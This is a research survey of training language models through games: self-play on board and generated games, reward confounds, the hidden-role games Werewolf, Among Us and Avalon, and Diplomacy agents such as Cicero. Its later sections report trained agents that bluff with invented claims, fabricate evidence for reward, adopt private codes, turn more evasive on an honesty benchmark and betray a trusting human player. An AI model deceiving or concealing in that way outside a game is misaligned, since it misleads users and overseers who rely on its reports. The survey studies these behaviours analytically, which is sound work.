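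A tic-tac-toe specialist trained against a fixed search program scored 88.0 when moving first in that game, while one trained by self-play scored 75.3. In Connect Four, which neither had practised, the self-play model scored 30.7 and the other scored 20.4. This supports self-play more strongly than SPIRAL's win rates do, because the model that did better at the training game did worse at a related one.

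In the main test of MARSHAL, several copies of the trained model worked together on maths and science questions. The average score rose from 72.5 to 76.0 when the copies debated each other, and from 79.1 to 82.2 when they cooperated in a framework called AutoGen. Without the cooperative game Hanabi in the training, the scores were 75.2 and 80.3, so Hanabi helped more when the copies had to cooperate. These differences are small, and a ten-point gain on AIME, a maths contest, amounts to three of its 30 questions.

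When the model worked alone, its average rose only from 60.7 to 62.8, and most of that gain came from one multiple-choice algebra test. On that test, the untrained model scored 39.8 working alone but 80.7 in the debate framework, so its low score may have had more to do with how it presented its answers than with its algebra.

### Hundreds of generated games

Both projects relied on a few handwritten games. *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to invent more. GPT-5 writes a description of each game and a few functions that decide, for example, which moves are legal and who has won. Fixed code handles everything else, including the rewards and the hidden cards. In one of the new games, a player who completes a square of their own stones loses. In another, players add up their cards and divide the sum by a set number, and the hand with the largest remainder wins.

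Code that runs can still implement the wrong game. Li and colleagues replay each game from fixed random seeds to check that it ends, that the rewards sum to zero and that hidden cards stay hidden. Qwen3-32B then programs the game again from the description alone, and the two versions must produce the same results. These checks caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted to test them. Only comparing the two versions caught games that declared the loser the winner. The final collection had 26 new games plus SPIRAL's three, in 336 variants of rules, size and wording.

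With so many variants, SPIRAL's running averages become unreliable because each one rests on only a few games. Li and colleagues use a pooled baseline:

$$b = \frac{K \bar{y} + \kappa m}{K + \kappa}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average return of the $K$ other games in the batch with the same rules, board size and seat, and $m$ is the return predicted from those features by a model fitted to all earlier batches. The constant $\kappa$, set to 4, controls the prediction's weight. Each variant is normally played five times per batch, so $K$ is also 4 and the average and the prediction have equal weight. If the other four games had returns of +1, +1, +1 and −1, their average is 0.5. With a prediction of 0.1, the baseline is 0.3, and a win has an advantage of 0.7.

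The method then reduces each move's advantage by half the estimated value of the position before that move. If the player was already close to winning, with a value of 0.8, the advantage of 0.7 shrinks to 0.3. A move that finishes a nearly won game therefore gets less credit than one that turned the game around.

Li and colleagues checked the baseline by freezing a partly trained model and playing 1,500 games with it. The pooled baseline predicted expected returns with a mean squared error of 0.096, compared with 0.240 for the average alone and 0.129 for the prediction alone.

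### Distillation did most of the work

GameSmith trains a small model in two stages. In the first, called distillation, the small model learns to imitate a larger one, Qwen3-32B, which plays the generated games against itself. The small model plays against itself only in the second stage. The table shows average scores on 13 benchmarks of maths, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The "non-game" column is a control in which the small model learned from the same amount of text, taken from Qwen3-32B's solutions to logic, spatial and maths problems.

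| Model | Before | Non-game distillation | Game distillation | Game distillation, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct (12B) | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |

On Qwen3-4B-Base, distillation from games added 17.0 points and self-play added another 2.4. Distillation from non-game problems alone added 15.3, so most of the improvement came from copying a stronger model's reasoning and did not depend on games. Distillation from games still worked slightly better on three of the four models. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it raised maths scores by about five points more than distillation from non-game problems did, although the games contain no maths problems. Games also need no answer key, whereas the non-game problems came from eight datasets with known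 answers. On the fourth model, Mistral-Nemo, the non-game problems worked much better, and distillation from SPIRAL's three games left the model slightly worse than before.

The self-play gains, between 0.3 and 2.8 points, may be slightly overstated because Li and colleagues report a selected checkpoint from each self-play run but the final weights from each distillation run. The twelve self-play runs also took about 9,100 GPU-hours, compared with about 360 for the sixteen distillation runs.

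The pooled baseline seems to matter. With SPIRAL's baseline on the same games and the same distilled model, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 62.7, and two of the four models ended below their starting points.

Two other results suggest that the small model mainly picks up a way of reasoning. Deleting the reasoning from the teacher's games and keeping only the moves lowered Qwen3-4B-Base's score from 45.5 to 28.8, because the model then answered benchmark questions without working them out. The score also leveled off after about 1,000 recorded games. Adding variety helped more than adding games. With the number of recorded games fixed, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 increased the average score from 59.1 to 63.5.

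### Could almost any training have done this?

Qwen base models can improve at maths even when their training rewards are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test.

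One explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6 percent of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8 percent. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) supports this explanation with tests on newly generated calculations. On those, correct rewards brought steady improvement, random rewards brought little or none, and rewards for wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. A competing explanation is that a limit on the size of each training update strengthens habits the model already has, such as reasoning in the style of computer code. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

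SPIRAL and GameSmith used the newer Qwen3 models, but *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same signs of memorisation in Qwen3-8B and none in Llama or OLMo. Even so, memorisation is a poor explanation for SPIRAL's overall results. It should produce the largest gains on old, widely copied tests, yet Qwen3-4B-Base gained only 4.8 points on MATH500. It gained 7.1 on AIME 2025, a contest held shortly before the model's release, and 11.3 on MMLU-Pro. Octothinker, a Llama-based model, also gained 8.0 points on average.

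A more likely confound is that base models often score below their ability because they ramble, ignore the requested format or never state a final answer. Many kinds of training can fix this. In SPIRAL's games, untrained Qwen3-4B-Base won less often against Gemini-2.0-Flash than a player choosing random moves did (17.5 versus 24.5 percent in tic-tac-toe). Nearly half of Octothinker's total gain came from the two non-maths tests. On one of them, GPQA-Diamond, it had started at 22.1 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

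The starting scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the prompt's format can substantially change the scores of untrained Qwen-Math models. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B-Base started at 73.4 percent in SPIRAL's tests, 63.2 in GameSmith's and 56.4 in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026). Each project trained the model on games in a different way, and the scores rose to 78.2, 79.4 and 74.0 respectively. The gap between the highest and lowest scores shrank from 17 points to about 5, as one would expect if much of the training taught the model to give answers in a form that the test accepts.

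Molfetta and colleagues also tested whether the quality of play matters. Specialised programs learned four board games by self-play and search, and the language model then learned from explanations of their moves rather than by playing against itself. This raised its average on six maths benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6. Training it the same way on moves from a simple rule-following bot raised the average to 33.9, so 9.8 of the 12.5 points gained did not require expert play.

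Training without an opponent can also bring similar gains, as Zhao and colleagues found when a model trained on coding exercises it wrote itself. A direct test of SPIRAL would keep its self-play games but pick each winner by coin toss. The closest experiment is SPIRAL's run against random opponents, and the collapse in that run suggests that meaningless practice is not enough. But a random opponent changes the games as well as the reward, so the result isn't conclusive.

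### Models that already reason

If games mostly bring out abilities that a base model already has, they should help less when earlier training has already brought those abilities out. The results fit this prediction. In SPIRAL, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already trained on reasoning, gained 1.4. MARSHAL similarly improved Qwen3-4B by two points when the model worked alone.

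A model's size mattered much less than its earlier training. SPIRAL improved Qwen3-8B-Base by 10.1 points, almost as much as it improved the 4-billion-weight version, and MARSHAL still helped Qwen3-8B when several copies worked together. None of these projects trained a model with more than 13 billion weights, so their results don't show how games would affect the much larger models that companies sell.

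A model can get better at games without improving at maths. When Molfetta and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched on, its win rate in unfamiliar board games rose from 53.7 to 62.7 percent, but its maths average barely moved, from 74.9 to 75.0. Llama-3.1-8B also won slightly more games, but its maths average fell by 0.3 points.

### Do the models play well?

Kuhn poker is a small game, but it is a demanding test of whether self-play has come close to an equilibrium. Good play requires bluffing with a weak card only some of the time, and self-play can cycle around the right frequency without settling on it.

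SPIRAL and GameSmith measured win rates, which are weak evidence about whether self-play improves reasoning. SPIRAL's negotiation specialist won 98.6 percent of its games of Pig Dice, a game about when to stop rolling, against Gemini-2.0-Flash, but 1.1 percent against SPIRAL's other two specialists. GameSmith's final 4-billion-weight model won 42.5 percent of its short series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, on variants it had not practised. Before self-play, it had won 39.7 percent.

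Draws are just as hard to interpret. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on SPIRAL's three games, the share of draws rose from 7 to 25 percent. The increase could reflect better play, since two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, but two copies of the model that overlook the same winning move will also draw.

Yuan and colleagues came closer by testing their models against a Nash equilibrium player in Kuhn poker and an approximate one in Leduc Hold'em, a larger poker game. Such a player is hard to beat, but it does not look for an opponent's weaknesses. In matching pennies, an equilibrium player chooses at random, so someone who always shows heads breaks even against it on average but loses every round to anyone who notices the pattern. A model can therefore do well against an equilibrium player even if a trained opponent would beat it easily. Kuhn poker is small enough for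 a computer to calculate exploitability exactly, but none of the three projects reports it.

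## What do models learn from games of hidden roles?

In a hidden-role game, a few players secretly work against the rest, and everyone argues about who they are. Players have to work out what others know from conversation and change what others believe. Training makes language models better at finding the hidden players, and in the most careful test so far, that skill also worked against an unfamiliar opponent. The hiding skills the models learned worked only against the opponent they had trained against.

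### Werewolf and the problem of free speech

The best-studied game is Werewolf. In the seven-player version, two players are Werewolves and know each other's roles. The other five, a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers, form the village and know only their own roles. At night the Werewolves pick a victim, the Seer learns whether a player of its choice is a Werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player without knowing whom the Werewolves picked. In the morning the players hear who died, speak in turn and vote on whom to expel. The village wins by removing both Werewolves. The Werewolves win once they make up half of the remaining players.

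The game is zero-sum between the two teams, but the villagers must also cooperate without knowing who is on their side. The guarantees for self-play in two-player zero-sum games therefore don't apply.

Speech causes a more practical difficulty, because the methods that mastered poker compare the values of a fixed list of actions. Votes and night moves fit on such a list, but a player can say anything in the discussion. A handwritten list leaves out most statements, and an opponent can exploit a player by saying something that isn't on it. If a language model chooses freely instead, its choices can be biased. *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) showed this with 100 games of rock-paper-scissors. GPT-4 correctly reasoned in every game that it should pick at random with equal odds, yet it favoured rock.

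### Choosing among suggested statements

Xu and colleagues did not fine-tune the language model. The model sorts the game's history into facts, likely truths and likely lies, predicts each player's role, and proposes several different actions or statements. A small neural network then compares each proposal with the situation and picks one, so the options don't have to come from a fixed list. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train only this network, in games with a population of its earlier versions and language models instructed to play in six fixed styles.

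The agent played 100 games in each pairing with four other agents and had the highest win rate on both sides. It also lost some of the language model's odd habits. On the first night, the Doctor knows only that it is not a Werewolf, so it should protect itself. The trained agent did so 94 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for the language model alone.

Population play seemed to help a little. Against copies of the finished agent, a version trained by self-play won 26 percent of games as the village and 66 percent as the Werewolves, while the finished agent won 30 and 70 percent. These gaps are about as large as the reported uncertainty.

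### Solving a smaller game

The small network can only choose from what the language model suggests. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game with Iterative Latent Space Policy Optimization*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that trains the language model as well, in this case Llama-3-8B. The model first plays every role against itself and writes several distinct statements at each turn. An embedding model turns each statement into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm groups similar statements into clusters. Each cluster, such as claiming to be the Seer, counts as one action, which makes the game small enough for a solver.

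The solver is counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for poker. It keeps a running total for each action $a$, called its regret:

$$R_t(a) = R_{t-1}(a) + u_t(a) - u_t(\sigma_t)$$

Here $u_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of taking action $a$ while everyone else plays as they do in round $t$, and $u_t(\sigma_t)$ is the expected payoff of the player's current policy $\sigma_t$. An action has positive regret if the player would have done better by taking it in every round so far. In the basic version of the method, the next policy gives each action with positive regret a probability proportional to that regret and never takes the others.

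Suppose a Werewolf starts by choosing among three clusters with equal odds, and the payoff is its chance of winning.

| Cluster | Payoff, round 1 | Regret after round 1 | Payoff, round 2 | Regret after round 2 | Next probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pose as a Villager | 0.6 | 0 | 0.7 | +0.2 | 40% |
| Pose as the Seer | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0.5 | +0.3 | 60% |
| Say little | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 0% |

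The average payoff in round 1 is 0.6, so only posing as the Seer has positive regret, and the Werewolf always poses as the Seer in round 2. By then the villagers have become suspicious of Seer claims, and the payoff drops to 0.5. Posing as a Villager would have earned 0.7, so its regret rises by 0.2, and the Werewolf mixes the two bluffs in round 3.

The full method also accounts for how likely the other players are to bring about each situation. Xu and colleagues use neural networks to estimate the regrets. The proof that the average policy reaches an equilibrium covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't apply to a game with seven players who hold separate secrets.

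The last step fine-tunes the language model on pairs of its own statements, making the one from the better cluster more likely. Xu and colleagues write that they prefer the statement with lower regret, but under their formula higher regret marks the better action, so either the description or the formula probably has its sign reversed. The fine-tuned model then produces new statements, which form new clusters, and the process repeats.

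Xu and colleagues ran three iterations and had each version play 100 games per side against the final one. The win rate rose from 54 to 63 to 73 percent as the Werewolves, and from 18 to 23 to 27 percent as the village. Against the same opponent, the 2024 agent won 69 percent of its games as the Werewolves and 25 percent as the village, so the newer method's lead over that agent is well within the margin of error.

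After the first iteration, the Werewolves' statements included a cluster in which the speaker gave away its role. This cluster later disappeared, and new ones formed in which a Werewolf posed as the Seer and reported invented findings, or defended its partner and cast suspicion on someone else. The Seer at first either kept quiet or revealed what it knew, but by the third iteration it was asking all the villagers to vote for a particular suspect. The villagers' accuracy in identifying the Werewolves rose from 59 to 72 percent. Both bluffing and detection seem to have improved, but the only opponent in these tests was the final version of the same agent.

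### Judging single replies

A Werewolf player can argue well and still lose, so the result of a game is weak evidence about any one speech. In *Multi-agent KTO* (MaKTO), Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore labelled individual replies as good or bad. Their model first learned to imitate 17 experienced players, who had written down their reasoning during 331 games of nine-player Werewolf. It then played with a varied pool of models, including GPT-4o and Claude. The researchers used simple rules to label votes and night moves. For example, it was good for the Witch, a villager with a dose of poison, to use it on a Werewolf. A speech usually counted as bad if the other players then voted the speaker out, and a language model checked speeches against the facts of the game. Training made good replies more likely and bad ones less likely, without needing to compare two replies to the same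 situation.

The 72-billion-parameter version of MaKTO won 61 percent of its games on average, with 100 games per pairing, including 65 percent against GPT-4o and 62 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Imitation alone had brought the average to 55 percent. When Ye and colleagues replaced one role, the Guard, with a new one, the Hunter, MaKTO's average fell to 56 percent. That was no better than GPT-4o's average, and GPT-4o won 54 percent of the games between them. Much of MaKTO's lead over GPT-4o evidently depended on the roles it had practised.

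Ye and colleagues also tested whether the varied partners mattered, using 14-billion-weight models and equal amounts of training data.

| Training partners | Win rate against the imitation model | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the imitation model | 62% | 44% |
| Varied models | 52% | 63% |

The model that practised only with copies of the imitation model beat that model more often but did much worse against GPT-4o. One would expect this if self-play mainly teaches a model to beat its training partner.

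### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles* (OMAR), nevertheless returned to self-play and to rewards for winning. A single model, Qwen3-4B, plays every role. Each player on the winning side earns 1 and each loser earns 0, with a quarter deducted for players eliminated early. The method estimates an advantage for each turn and divides it among that turn's tokens.

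One team always wins, so some replies are rewarded even when everyone plays badly. The models tended to repeat the instructions or mix languages. To limit this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the models to imitate human games, had GPT-5 cancel the reward for poor turns, and stopped training when the problem became severe. Training failed without these measures.

With the trained model, the Werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 percent. The model was tested in 100 conversations against its untrained version, so the opponent was weak. Jiang and colleagues also report that Werewolves who survived to the end concealed their identity in 59 percent of interactions, compared with 35 percent for those voted out. This suggests that concealment helps a Werewolf survive, but it doesn't show that training made concealment more common, because these figures don't compare models before and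 after training.

### Rewarding listening and persuasion

Another approach is to reward the social skills themselves. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) does this in a text version of Among Us, in which four crewmates carry out tasks in a grid of rooms while one imposter tries to kill them. When someone finds a body, the players discuss it and vote. After each message, every living crewmate is asked whom they suspect. Training for listening raises the probability that each crewmate gives to the true imposter. The speaker's reward is the change in the sum of these probabilities. If three crewmates give the imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2 before a message and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3 after it, the sum rises from 0.9 to 1.4 and the reward is 0.5.

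With both signals, a 1.5-billion-parameter model won twice as often as one trained only on the game's rewards. Most of the gain came from the listening signal. Sarkar and colleagues also alternated between training new imposters against the crewmates and retraining the crewmates. Over several rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent.

Private codes also emerged here, as they had in Hanabi. When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes stopped speaking, so that only the imposter talked and everyone voted it out. This won nearly every game at first, but it would fail if the imposter also stayed silent or a crewmate spoke because they didn't know the code. Sarkar and colleagues prevented it by freezing one crewmate during training, so the others had to make sense to a partner who wasn't learning their code.

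In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied reading other players and influencing them separately, mostly in Werewolf and Avalon. In Avalon, players vote on who goes on a series of missions, which hidden evil players try to sabotage. If the good side wins the missions, the evil side can still win if its Assassin identifies Merlin, a good player who knows who is evil.

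Rewarding models only for winning gave erratic results. In Werewolf, the average reward climbed to 0.88 and then fell to 0.38. In Avalon, only the Assassin improved steadily. It learned to agree briefly with whatever the other players said and to focus on naming Merlin, the one decision that clearly affected its reward.

Direct rewards worked better. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from about 55 to 78 percent at inferring hidden teams from Avalon transcripts, and from 46 to 65 percent at finding Werewolves. To measure influence, Zhang and colleagues had agents vote on an Avalon team before and after receiving the model's message. After training, the second vote went the intended way 11 to 21 percentage points more often across five models. Success at steering votes towards an innocent player in a short form of Werewolf improved less evenly, by 2 to 29 points.

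They then trained one model to play the whole good side in complete games. Its reward combined reading, influence and events such as expelling a Werewolf, but left out the final result. The win rate rose from about 25 percent to almost 100 in six-player Werewolf, from 10 to at least 95 in nine-player Werewolf, and from near zero to between 65 and 75 in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained model also played 100 games against each of nine other models, and its win rate ranged from 72 percent against Kimi-K2.5 to 96 percent against Qwen3-4B. There are no matching results for the untrained model, so it is hard to tell how much of this success came from training.

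### Finding transfers better than hiding

He, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest test of what carries over in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They first trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the turns of winning players. They then trained it on wins and losses in three hidden-role games, where it controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation model controlled its teammates, and Gemma-3-27B played the opposing team. This second stage raised its win rate against Gemma from 57 to 81 percent in those games, and from 40 to 54 percent in three games it had never practised.

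He and colleagues also split the results by side and added an opponent not used in training. Each figure below covers 360 games, pooled over all six kinds of game.

| Side | Opponent | After imitation | After win/loss training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding hidden players | Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Finding hidden players | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Staying hidden | Gemma-3-27B | 51.9% | 74.4% |
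| Staying hidden | Qwen3.8-27B (new) | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Against a new opponent, almost all of the improvement at finding hidden players remained, but the improvement at staying hidden disappeared. This is probably because evidence such as a contradictory claim means much the same whoever is playing, whereas a bluff only has to fool the players who hear it. Midway through training, 45 percent of the hidden players' speeches nearly copied something an opponent had said, up from 2 percent. The explanation is tentative because only one new opponent was tested, but it fits MaKTO's trouble with self-play.

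The gains in unpractised games are less reliable. The 54 percent comes from the best point in the main run, and it fell to 45 after a third more training. A repeat of the run had fallen to 38 percent by the same point, but ten shorter runs averaged 46, still above the imitation model's 40. Self-play raised the win rate in the practised games to 69 percent without the model playing against Gemma, so not all of the learning depended on that opponent's habits. But after about 90 updates, the self-play model began to produce endless replies.

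He and colleagues conclude that wins and losses are a sufficient reward, whereas Zhang and colleagues found them unreliable. The results may differ because He's model had already learned to take part sensibly by imitating winning players. But MaKTO also started from imitation, and it did better with labelled replies than with wins and losses.

### Games with people

Xu and colleagues recruited 160 people to test their 2024 agent. Playing with six people, the agent won 36 percent of games as a villager and 67 percent as a werewolf, close to the 38 and 66 percent that a person won in its place. Each figure covers 100 games. The language model without the trained network won 29 and 54 percent, so the training also helped in games with people.

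Ye and colleagues set a harder test, in which MaKTO controlled one whole team against experienced players who had each played over a thousand games. It won 12 of 20 games, but an evenly matched team would win at least that many about a quarter of the time. In 30 further games with mixed teams, it won 62 percent, compared with a human average of 54 percent. Players could not tell whether MaKTO was human, guessing correctly 49 percent of the time. They guessed correctly 53 percent of the time for the version trained only by imitation, so the human style came mostly from copying people. None of these tests gave people long to look for weaknesses, so they provide little evidence about how exploitable MaKTO is.

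Zhang and colleagues instead collected blinded ratings of complete games. The overall score rose from 1.43 before training to 2.52 after, on a five-point scale. They describe the raters as human, but at least some were probably language models, because they also repeat the analysis without games whose opponent belonged to the evaluator's "model family".

### Lying inside and outside the game

Models also deceive in roles that don't call for it. Sarkar and colleagues found that crewmates often made up evidence against the true imposter. Their reward depended on whether the other players came to suspect the right player, so an invented sighting earned as much reward as a real one.

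In He and colleagues' games, training after the imitation stage changed how hidden players lied. The share of their speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22 to 34 percent, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 8 percent. An accusation is safer than a false claim about what happened, because players can't use the record of the game to refute it.

A similar shift appeared outside the games. He and colleagues tested the model on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. The model told outright falsehoods in 62 percent of dialogues before any training, 47 percent after imitation and 31 percent after the longest win/loss training. But during that last stage, concealment and evasive answers rose from 27 to 45 percent, and the share of truthful answers did not change significantly. Counting only false statements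 would wrongly suggest that the model had become more honest.

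## What has Diplomacy shown about cooperation and betrayal?

Players of the board game Diplomacy choose their own allies and can abandon them at any time, whereas in hidden-role games the rules assign the sides. Programs have learned to play Diplomacy as well as strong human players, but only after their developers kept self-play close to how humans play. Cicero, the best known of these programs, won mostly because of its moves on the board. It seldom told outright lies, but it often stopped sending messages when telling the truth would have put it at a disadvantage. No published project appears to have trained a language model end to end on the full game, including the negotiation.

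### Seven powers and promises that bind nobody

Each of the seven players runs a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player starts with three or four centres and one army or fleet for each, and wins by holding 18. Before each turn, the players talk privately in pairs. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them all at once. A unit can stay put, move, carry an army across water, or support another unit, including another player's.

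Players need allies because an attacking unit can push out a single defender only with another unit's support. Suppose England promises to support a German fleet's move into Sweden. Germany has to order the move before it sees England's orders. If England ordered something else, the attack may fail, and the rules don't penalize England for breaking its promise.

Many games end in a draw. A common scoring system then gives player $i$, who holds $C_i$ centres, the score

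$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}.$$

If the players hold 10, 8, 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1 centres, the leader has 29 percent of the centres and scores 100/230, or about 43 percent. The scores always add up to 1, so the game is zero-sum apart from a constant, and the average score is one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

### Why two-player theory fails with seven players

Equilibrium play is safe in a two-player zero-sum game because an opponent can hurt a player only by gaining the same amount. This doesn't hold with three players, because one opponent's change of strategy can greatly hurt a player and benefit the other opponent.

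In a toy game, three players, A, B and C, share one point, and each names one of the others. If two players name each other, they get half a point each and the third gets nothing. Otherwise everyone gets a third. A and B naming each other is an equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing only their own choice. B and C naming each other is also an equilibrium. A player who learned to be A in the first equilibrium gets nothing when playing with B and C from the second, even though all three are following equilibrium policies.

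Diplomacy has many possible conventions about whom to trust and how to signal that trust. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) points out that even with unlimited computation, self-play would not arrive at the conventions people use. Language is the clearest case, since agents inventing their own would almost certainly not arrive at English.

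The evidence comes from "no-press" Diplomacy, which forbids talk, so players can signal only through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) introduced DORA, a program that learned by self-play without any human games and became superhuman in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, one copy of DORA did no better than average against six copies of a program built on human data. When one copy of that program played six copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin, which would be hard to explain by DORA's weakness alone. More likely, each group had settled on an equilibrium in which the other's strategy did poorly, as in Hanabi.

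### Keeping self-play close to human play

The remedy that worked was a penalty for playing unlike a person. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) introduced the method, called piKL. A model first learns from records of human games how likely people are to choose each action. Call this human policy $\tau_i$. Each player $i$ then maximises

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

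where $u_i$ is the expected value of policy $\pi_i$ against the other players' policies, $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi_i$ departs from the human policy, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. If $Q_i(a)$ is the value of action $a$, the best policy is

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q_i(a)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Suppose people choose a familiar move with value 0.5 80 percent of the time and an odd move with value 0.7 the other 20 percent. With $\lambda = 1$, the policy picks the odd move 23 percent of the time, barely more than people do. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it picks it 65 percent of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.01$ almost always. A move that people almost never make must have a much higher value than the alternatives to be chosen.

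Each player's values depend on what the other players do, so the planner works in rounds. In each round, it computes every player's values against the current policies of the others, applies the formula, and averages the result into that player's policy. This provably converges to an equilibrium of the game with the penalty included.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues used this planner in self-play to train Diplodocus, which also plays the game without talk. It models the other players as varying in how closely they follow human habits, but picks its own moves with a very small $\lambda$. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, each game had one program and six humans. The table shows each program's average score over 50 games and its rank among the 43 participants who played at least five games.

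| Program | Training | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation of human play | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% | 32 |

The tournament's standard errors of three or four points are small enough to distinguish Diplodocus's score from DORA's, but not from BRBot's or those of the best people. In a larger set of games among programs, where the standard error was one point, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29 percent, BRBot 18 and DORA 13.

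DNVI, another program in that set, began from an imitation of human play and then trained through self-play without a penalty for departing from it. It scored 15 percent, hardly better than DORA, and its moves became less human as training went on. Starting from human play was not enough here, and the program needed to be kept close to it throughout training.

Diplodocus stayed close to human habits but could still betray a player who trusted it. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes one such game in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of firsthand accounts of surprising AI behaviour. Zijlstra was playing Austria, and Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into an Austrian home centre. It then built fleets, which threatened Austria less than armies would have, and repeatedly gave Austrian units support they did not need. Zijlstra took this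 as an offer of alliance. When he left a border lightly guarded, Diplodocus attacked at once.

### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta's Cicero added conversation. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes its two main parts, a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages.

On each turn, a model trained on human games uses the board and the conversation so far to estimate what each player is likely to do. piKL takes these estimates as its human policy and adjusts them for what would benefit each player. Cicero then picks the action with the best value against the predicted moves, with a small penalty for actions a person would be unlikely to choose after that conversation. It also picks the partner's move that would benefit Cicero most, among those the partner might plausibly accept. This pair of actions is called an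 intent, and the language model writes a message that fits it. Cicero repeats the process whenever it sends or receives a message.

In one example, Cicero plays France and proposes to England that they stop fighting. If England agrees, Cicero predicts with 85 percent probability that England will retreat, and pulls its own fleet back. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts with about 90 percent probability that England will attack, and keeps its armies on the coast.

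The language model had 2.7 billion weights and learned by imitating nearly 13 million messages from 40,408 human games. To train it on intents, the researchers labelled each message with the orders it implied. The labels came from a model trained only on situations in which the player did not seem to be lying. Filters then removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would have lowered Cicero's expected score.

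The planner's value estimates came from self-play with the penalty but without dialogue, because simulating the conversations would have taken far too much computation. The researchers relied instead on a joint human policy for all seven players' moves, which reflects the deals people had made in conversation. Reinforcement learning therefore never changed the model that wrote the messages.

Cicero entered an online league anonymously in 2022 and played 40 games against 82 people, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It ranked in the top tenth of participants who played more than one game, and second of the 19 who played at least five. Its average score was 25.8 percent, far above the 14.3 percent of an average player. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues note that Cicero's score was more than double its opponents' average of 12.4 percent, but this comparison is less fair because scores add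 up to 100 percent, so when one player scores 25.8 percent, the other six must average about 12.4.

### Did Cicero win by talking?

A league score reflects both how well a player negotiates and how good its moves are. To separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 further games, reported in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. The players knew some of their opponents were programs. Before each round of talks, they entered their planned moves. They also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as a lie or not.

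Copies of Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats and won 20 of the 24 games. If all the players had been equally skilled, the copies would have won about 14. Cicero was clearly the stronger side, but its advantage was smaller than it looks from the win count alone.

Wongkamjan and colleagues measured persuasion with a program that extracts proposed moves from messages. They counted an attempt as successful if the recipient made the proposed move without having planned it before the talks.

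| Sender | Recipient | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 21.1% |
| Cicero | Human | 10.9% |
| Human | Cicero | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 7.0% |

People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's mind. Distrust may explain part of the gap, since players got good at telling which opponents were programs. Cicero was also hard to persuade, so people did not find an easy way to exploit it through conversation, though they had only 24 games to look for one.

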